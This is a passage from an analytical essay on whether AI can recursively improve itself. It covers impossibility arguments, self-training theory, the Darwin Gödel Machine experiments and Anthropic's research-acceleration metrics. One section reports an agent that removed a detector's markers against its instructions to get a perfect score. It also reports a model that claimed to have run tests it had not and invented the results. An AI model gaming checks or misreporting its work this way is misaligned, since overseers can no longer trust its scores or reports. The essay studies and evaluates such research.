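Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), they think that progress in AI will in practical terms bring it no closer to the full abilities of the human brain. Smith's colleague at Buffalo Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

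1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith say that by "impossible" they mean that no solution exists for purely mathematical reasons, as with the halting problem. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. He points out that saying we "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker one. They argue that no existing kind of mathematical model works for complex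 systems. They add that a suitable new method would have to be a greater discovery than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out such a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that a machine needs exact predictions to replace people in complex surroundings, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have no such proof either, and Rapaport thinks it is more relevant whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. People deal with a complex world using partial and often mistaken models of it, and he sees no reason why a machine could not do the same.

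Step 2 is doubtful for a related reason. Rapaport notes that most AI researchers want to produce results similar to the brain's, possibly by other methods, rather than copy the brain in every detail. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they say that any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This may well be true of a model that has to predict what one particular brain will do, but an artificial mind does not need to do that. A software copy of Einstein's brain could have different thoughts from the original within a minute and still be as good at physics.

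One of their more specific claims has aged badly. They wrote that no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he doubts that it understands what it says.

Their book does establish that many existing mathematical methods cannot predict complex systems exactly, which gives some reason to expect that emulating a brain will be difficult. In a later draft, *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted. He infers that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This is correct, but the lack of a proof that AI can't match human intelligence does not make it likely that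 it will.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models can produce unlimited amounts of text, so one might hope to train each model on text from the last and get a better model every time. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this does not work without something else. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different texts, and R those of the new one. The usual training method penalises the new model for giving low probability to texts that appear in its training data. If all of these come from the old model, the average penalty is

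H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is, and the new model cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are the same. The best possible result of the training is therefore an exact copy of the old model, and copying does not favour true statements over false ones.

A model that learns from a limited number of its predecessor's outputs tends to lose diversity. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation draws N samples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. They measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ, which falls on average by a fraction 1/N in every generation. If a model starts with ten equally common answers to a question, this chance is 90%. With 100 samples per generation, it falls on average to 45% after about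 69 generations, and eventually only one answer is left, which may not be the best one. With a million samples, reaching 45% takes about 690,000 generations, so the loss can be too slow to matter.

Outside data changes the result. Suppose that each generation mixes some data from a fixed outside source with the output of its predecessor. If the outside share is always 10%, the gap between the model and the source shrinks by 10% each time, and falls below half its original size after seven generations. It is tempting to conclude that the outside share must never fall below some minimum, but Zenil and colleagues reject this as too strong. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the gap remains after 99 generations, and it goes on shrinking towards zero, even though the share does too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original gap remains forever. The outcome depends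 on whether the shares add up to infinity. (This calculation ignores the noise from limited samples, which also has to stay small relative to the outside share.)

The outside signal can also be a check on the system's output rather than new data. A program can generate mathematical proofs and have a proof checker reject the bad ones, or rewrite its own code and measure whether the new version runs faster. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Yudkowsky mentions in his reply to Chollet, far surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. It generated all of its own games, but the rules of Go determined who had won. Zenil and colleagues accept such cases as genuine improvement, since something other than the model decides what counts as success. They also distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from the world. A machine that ran its own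 experiments could work without any human help and still receive corrections from outside.

A closed system can improve too, as long as it does more than imitate itself. By a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, no amount of computation can add information about the outside world beyond what a system's inputs contain. But a system may still have to search for information it already contains. Suppose a machine has 1,024 closed boxes, one of which holds a coin. Identifying the right box takes 10 bits of information, meaning the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Opening half the boxes gives the machine 5.5 bits on average, and opening them all gives it the full 10, without any new input from outside. Much of mathematics and programming consists of this kind of search, so a machine could get much better at them without new data.

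Zenil and colleagues claim in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". They use the term for any system that builds explicit programs, equations or rules and tests them, including a neural network that does this. They say that the newest commercial systems already combine neural networks with such methods, which makes them better candidates for self-improvement, though still limited ones. Their theorem establishes only that pure self-imitation gives no direction for improvement. Anyone who predicts that a model will improve by training on its own output therefore has to say what separates the good output from the bad.

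Evidence from existing systems fits this. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found the best results in systems with strong outside checks, such as formal proof checkers, and the weakest in models that judge their own work. Zhang and colleagues report that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated depend on outside benchmarks and standards set by people. Chen and colleagues warn that they could not see unpublished work inside the leading AI companies, where the most advanced systems are.

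Nearly all the systems in the survey improve against a fixed standard. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the easier case, because the rules of Go, for example, never need improving. An intelligence explosion would involve machines that take on new kinds of task and revise their own tests, and such a machine could accept changes that only make it more consistent with itself. None of the theorems above proves that this must happen. Preventing it would require a check that the machine could not rewrite, such as the result of an experiment.

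## Turning an informal claim into one that can be tested

An experiment can test a claim only if someone has worked out which result would count against it. In an essay for Pebblebed, Keith Adams complains that worries about superintelligence are not falsifiable enough, meaning that no possible observation would clearly contradict them. He also calls the probability of doom that many worried people quote a type error rather than a number. Adams does not discuss self-improvement, but his objection would also apply to an intelligence explosion, since that idea relies on the same undefined word, "intelligence".

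### Vague claims and untestable ones

Adams thinks that attempts to define intelligence fail because people stop calling a mental process intelligence once researchers can systematise and measure it. If he is right, a machine could pass any number of tests without settling the argument over whether it is intelligent. This is a good reason to agree on a test before anyone runs it.

Precision is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be falsifiable. "Somebody will one day find a prime number with exactly a trillion digits" is precise, but no observation can contradict it because there is always more time. "Tomorrow will be much hotter than today" is vague, but a snowstorm tomorrow would contradict it. Many predictions of an intelligence explosion are untestable simply because they have no date. Similarly, one real case proves a claim that something is possible, but no number of failed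 attempts refutes it.

Adams would rather talk about hardness, the concept behind the NP-hard problems in the previous section. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory that any method would need to solve them, so its limits apply to every solver, however clever. One of his examples of a hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. He suggests using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. He expects AI systems to run into natural barriers anyway.

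Computational hardness is useful for codes, but it doesn't help much with claims about self-improvement. It limits people and machines alike, so it doesn't show which is better at a task. A delivery company would pay for a program that plans routes 5% shorter than its staff can, even if nobody can find the shortest route. To prove that designing better AI is hard, someone would first have to define that task mathematically, which is the difficulty Adams started from. He also wants any case for extreme measures to rest on a theory at least as stringent as complexity theory. Extreme measures do need strong evidence, but measurements can provide it without a theorem, as they do when engineers close a cracked bridge.

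His complaint is fairer when an author treats an unmeasured quantity as if it had a size. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as a subtraction. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that without one the gap remains "conceptual shorthand". Such shorthand can help organise questions, but nobody can use it to show that the gap has doubled. They also split the route from an AI failure to human extinction into steps, and insist that evidence for one step does not support the whole route.

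### Testing a consequence of the claim

Doctors can test whether aspirin relieves pain without defining pain. They give some patients aspirin and others a placebo, and count how many in each group ask for another painkiller. Similarly, if AI systems are getting better at building AI systems, some specific part of that work should go faster or need less human help, and researchers can check this without defining intelligence.

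Take the loose claim that AI is starting to improve itself. Six steps turn it into something testable:

1. **Name the system.** "AI" might mean a language model, the software around it, or a whole company. The claim should also specify which parts of the system may change.
2. **Name the task.** It could be to make programs that train small neural networks run faster without losing accuracy.
3. **Choose a baseline.** The new version needs something to beat, such as the old version or a skilled engineer.
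4. **State the human share of the work.** People may choose the goal, suggest the changes, fix the errors or approve the result.
5. **Fix the resources.** A new version that gets ten times as much computing power may do better for that reason alone.
6. **Say what would count against the claim.** This means a number and a date, agreed in advance.

The testable claim might be that, by the end of 2027, version 2 of this coding system will achieve at least twice the average speed-up of version 1 on 20 unfamiliar training programs, with $1,000 of computing power for each program and no human help after the instructions. If version 2 achieves only 1.3 times version 1's speed-up, the prediction has failed.

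Someone still has to argue for a bridge premise, namely that the prediction follows from the original claim. If the prediction fails, a believer may answer that the test was too hard or the budget too small. That may be true, so the two sides should agree on such points beforehand. If the prediction succeeds, further tests would still have to rule out other explanations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

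The best-known system of this kind is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't require proof that a change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, observe that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. An extra testing tool, for instance, may help one language model but make another perform worse. Their system therefore makes a change and tests the result.

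What changes is a coding agent, a Python program through which a language model reads, writes and runs code. The language model itself stays frozen. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement to the parent's design.
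3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a proportion α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

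1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Among agents with no offspring, one that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth has about 0.05, so the system is about ten times as likely to pick the better one. Once the better agent has four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of the weaker one. So the system can return to a mediocre agent whose design may lead to better ones.

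Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Those Polyglot scores came from 50 tasks, and on the full benchmark the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A somewhat smaller gain on the full benchmark is normal, because the top scorer among many agents on a small sample usually owes part of its lead to luck.

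The improvements were practical changes that a human programmer might also have made. The agents gained a tool for replacing a single passage in a file, made several attempts at a task and chose the best, and took earlier attempts into account.

### Whether it became better at improving itself

A higher score at programming is self-improvement. It is recursive only if the later agents are also better at making changes, and this is where the controls matter. Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the process at a time:

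| Version of the process | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full process | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always continue from the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Always continue from the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |

In the control, where the first agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full process, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the gain therefore required no improvement in the agent making the changes. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the best evidence of recursion, because the control differed from the full process only in that agents could not use their own improvements to make the next change. Three runs of the full process on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points,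 so a 10-point lead is probably not luck if the control varies about as little.

A second comparison gives more direct evidence about the ability to make changes. In the full process, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. In a run of 80 agents, that is 41 working agents instead of 26. The later agents broke their offspring less often, which is a real but modest improvement in self-modification, although offspring that work aren't necessarily better.

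Zhang and colleagues rely mostly on an indirect argument. Modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so they make what they call a key assumption, that agents that are better at programming are also better at modifying themselves. A formal definition also needs a bridge premise of this kind. The assumption is more plausible for programming than it would be for most skills, but solving programming exercises and redesigning a coding agent could still require different abilities.

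People also contributed more than a reader might expect for a "self-improving" system. They chose the benchmarks and the language models, fixed the rule for picking parents, and wrote the instructions for the model that proposed improvements. That model saw the hidden tests for tasks that agents had failed, though Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no sign that agents had stored answers. The experiments also took considerable resources, and one run on SWE-bench lasted about two weeks.

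To find out whether the agents had merely adapted to their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave them different models and tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Other transfers were much weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the first agent by only about one percentage point when both used a Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take all these results as evidence of general improvement, but the last one is barely distinguishable from no improvement.

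### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from claiming to have run tests it hadn't run and inventing the results, which it sometimes did when its input grew very long. They inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents could score between 0 and 2, with 2 for no detected imitation and real tool use throughout.

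One agent scored 1.67 by making honest changes, such as deleting invented tool use from the text. Another reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, but it did this by removing the markers the detector relied on, against its instructions, and left the fault in place.

Ranking by score alone would have put the second agent above the first. The experimenters had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that agents cheated this way more often when the code was not hidden. The episode shows why step 6 should allow for inspecting how a system got its score, as well as the score itself. It doesn't undermine the results on SWE-bench, where success required code that passed tests.

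### High scores and good descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) have since directly tested the assumption that good programmers make good improvers. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, they used family trees of self-modifying agents to compare each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task version of SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's score accounted for only about 8% and 15%, respectively, of the variation in its best descendant's score.

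Chalmers's argument requires the ability of the best system an agent could create (G′) to keep pace with the agent's own ability (G). Here, an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants performed. This result doesn't refute the argument, because all the agents used the same frozen models and differed much less than successive generations of AI would. A score based on 60 tasks can also easily be off by about six points, and this noise lowers the measured correlation even when the underlying abilities are closely linked.

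Wang and colleagues propose to judge an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and its descendants. Suppose that each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30 and its three offspring pass 24, 25 and 26, so together they pass 105 of 240, or 44%. Agent B passes only 24, but its offspring pass 30, 32 and 34, so together they pass 120 of 240, or 50%. The new method would favour B as a parent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A.

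They left out the most closely related results so that the measure could not predict itself, and found that it had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the performance of the best later descendant. These figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without the weighting, the correlation on the SWE-bench tasks falls to 0.512, not far above the 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

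The paper also proves that a machine with perfect knowledge of which families will do best could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent matters. Nobody has such knowledge in practice, and the family average is an estimate of it.

The practical gains look smaller when counted in tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The first reached 32, and the second reached 34 with less than half the processor time. In a larger run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on the full 500-task benchmark from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set not used in that run, the initial agent solved 72, the final agent about 83, and a leading human-designed agent 82. This is decent evidence that the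 improvement carries over to new tasks, but the final agent is only level with human design in this narrow area.

### Changing the improver

A fixed procedure, written by people, determined what the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents tried to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the program that an agent can rewrite. This matters most outside programming. In the paper's example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at editing its own code, so its progress in poetry would not help it improve further.

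Their most informative experiment tested the improver separately from the skill it had improved. They evolved agents on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The transferred agents could still produce better graders. Each agent had a part that does the tasks and a part that makes changes, and when the experimenters transferred these separately, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. For example, the agents had given themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance, which are useful for improving almost anything.

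This is stronger evidence of recursion than a rising test score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that it does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The models were frozen, the tasks and tests were fixed, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments.

Other successors alter other parts of the process. Earlier agents usually based each change on a single failed attempt at one task, whereas *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that compare several agents' successes and failures before editing their code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) mentions Dream-RSI, a system that improves its exploration strategy by replaying past searches and leaves the coding agent unchanged. All of these systems might be called self-improving, but a result about one part of the process does not carry over to the other parts.

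In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out a series of increasingly strong claims about robots, each with the comparison that would establish it. The first three are that a robot gets better at a task such as grasping, that what it has learned helps it with later tasks, and that it improves how it learns, for instance by choosing more useful attempts to practise. Recursion also requires that gains from earlier improvements make the system's next revision better, and that the part that makes the revisions helps to improve itself again. They found studies that support the first three claims, but none of the physical studies they reviewed isolates gains from recursion.

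One could test in two rounds whether an AI's gains in its ability to improve AI systems help produce further gains. The original improver, A, first produces a new version of itself, B. A and B then each try to improve an identical copy of a fresh agent, with the same budget. If A raises the agent's score from 20% to 30% and B raises it to 35%, B is the better improver. In the second round, A and B each try to improve B, and the two resulting improvers are tested on new copies of the same agent. If the improver made by B raises the score to 42% and the one made by A raises it only to 37%, B's earlier gain helped produce the next one. If both reach 37%, the earlier gain did not help.

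### Fixed and movable standards

All these experiments depend on a standard that the system cannot change. Chen and colleagues' survey centers on the distinction between systems that have such a standard and systems that don't. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a set of tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also modifies the criteria or the mechanism for improvement, and there is no fixed external standard.

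The distinction is useful because the two kinds of improvement need different evidence. For bounded improvement, one can give the old and new versions the same tests. But if a system has rewritten its own marking scheme, a mark of 60 under the old scheme can't be compared with a mark of 90 under the new one. One remedy is to keep a sealed set of tests and give it to both versions. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), takes a middle course. It develops a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent but still runs the full Polyglot benchmark, which neither agent wrote.

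Chen and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of human involvement, which make step 4 easier to state. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system produces, evaluates and applies its changes without human review. These degrees describe who checks the work but don't address whether anyone has chosen the right goal.

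Even a fixed standard may measure the wrong thing. The survey describes a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improved much less consistently. A judge who read only the translations would see steady improvement and might never notice that a more elegant sentence was still mistranslated.

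### Anthropic's measures of its own research

The experiments above are small compared with AI development at the leading companies. Anthropic has published several measures of how much of that work its Claude models do. Each measures something different, and outsiders know the results mainly from the company's own publications.

The most widely reported figure is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, which the company put at over 80% in May 2026. Chen and colleagues repeat the figure, but say they use the essay it comes from to frame their survey, not as evidence. A share of code does not measure speed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the new constraint as Claude produces more code.

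Suppose that a research project used to take 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 20 for reviewing it, and 40 for deciding what to try and waiting for results. Claude now writes 80% of the code in almost no time, which cuts the writing to 8 hours, but reviewing takes 30 hours because there is more to read. The project now takes 78 hours, so research goes only about 28% faster.

Anthropic's index of AI-led research is closer to the claim about self-improvement. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about the result but not to dismiss it, because outside experts could rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. Close agreement would make the index much more credible.

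An accurate share could still mislead. Suppose the index counted projects, and a company had 100 of them, all led by people. If it then let an AI lead 35 minor projects that nobody would otherwise have done, the AI's share would be 35 out of 135, or 26%, but the original 100 projects would proceed as before. To learn whether the AI had sped up research, one would have to know how the important projects had progressed.

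Anthropic also measures how much Claude can speed up the code that trains models. This takes little judgement, because anyone with the programs and the same computers could time them before and after. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. A tenfold speed-up of a carelessly written program may be easier to achieve than a 10% speed-up of one that experts have spent years refining. The measurement also doesn't show who will decide what to train next.

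The company's threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration is closest to the original claim because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the share of work. It is also much harder to reach. In the example of the 100-hour project, even if writing code took no time and reviewing still took 20 hours, the project would take 60 hours, a speed-up of only 1.67. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports that progress has not reached this threshold, although by the company's own account Claude was writing most of the code and leading a quarter of the research.

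Testing such a threshold requires a baseline period, a measure of progress, a minimum duration and a way to account for extra staff and computers, because a company that doubled both might work twice as fast with no help from AI. Anthropic made the judgement on Opus 5.5 itself, and an outside assessor would need access to Anthropic's records to repeat it. Research could also run at twice its old speed for years without accelerating further, so reaching the threshold would not establish an explosion.

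Anthropic's forecasts also need to be made testable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company describes three possible futures: progress levels off, efficiency keeps rising while people continue to set the direction, or AI systems take over the whole process of improving themselves. Anthropic considers the first unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but growth that will later level off can look exponential at the start. A more useful forecast would name a measure and a year by which that measure should differ across the three futures. To distinguish the second from the third, the measure could be the share of research directions that no person chose, provided that people outside the company could check it.

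### Imprecise claims that fail

Evidence can count against a claim that hasn't gone through all six steps. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed on any reasonable reading of his rough definition. The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith made an equally imprecise claim about training a network for open conversation, which has become very hard to defend.

One can test a vague claim by listing its reasonable readings and checking whether the result satisfies all of them or none. Suppose somebody predicts that AI will make AI research "much faster" within two years, with the same staff and computers. One reader might take this to mean at least 1.5 times as fast, and another at least 10 times. If research turns out to be no faster, the prediction fails on both readings, and if it is 12 times as fast, the prediction succeeds on both. The vagueness of "much faster"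 matters only if the result falls between the two thresholds, such as three times as fast, because the readers will then disagree about whether the prediction succeeded.
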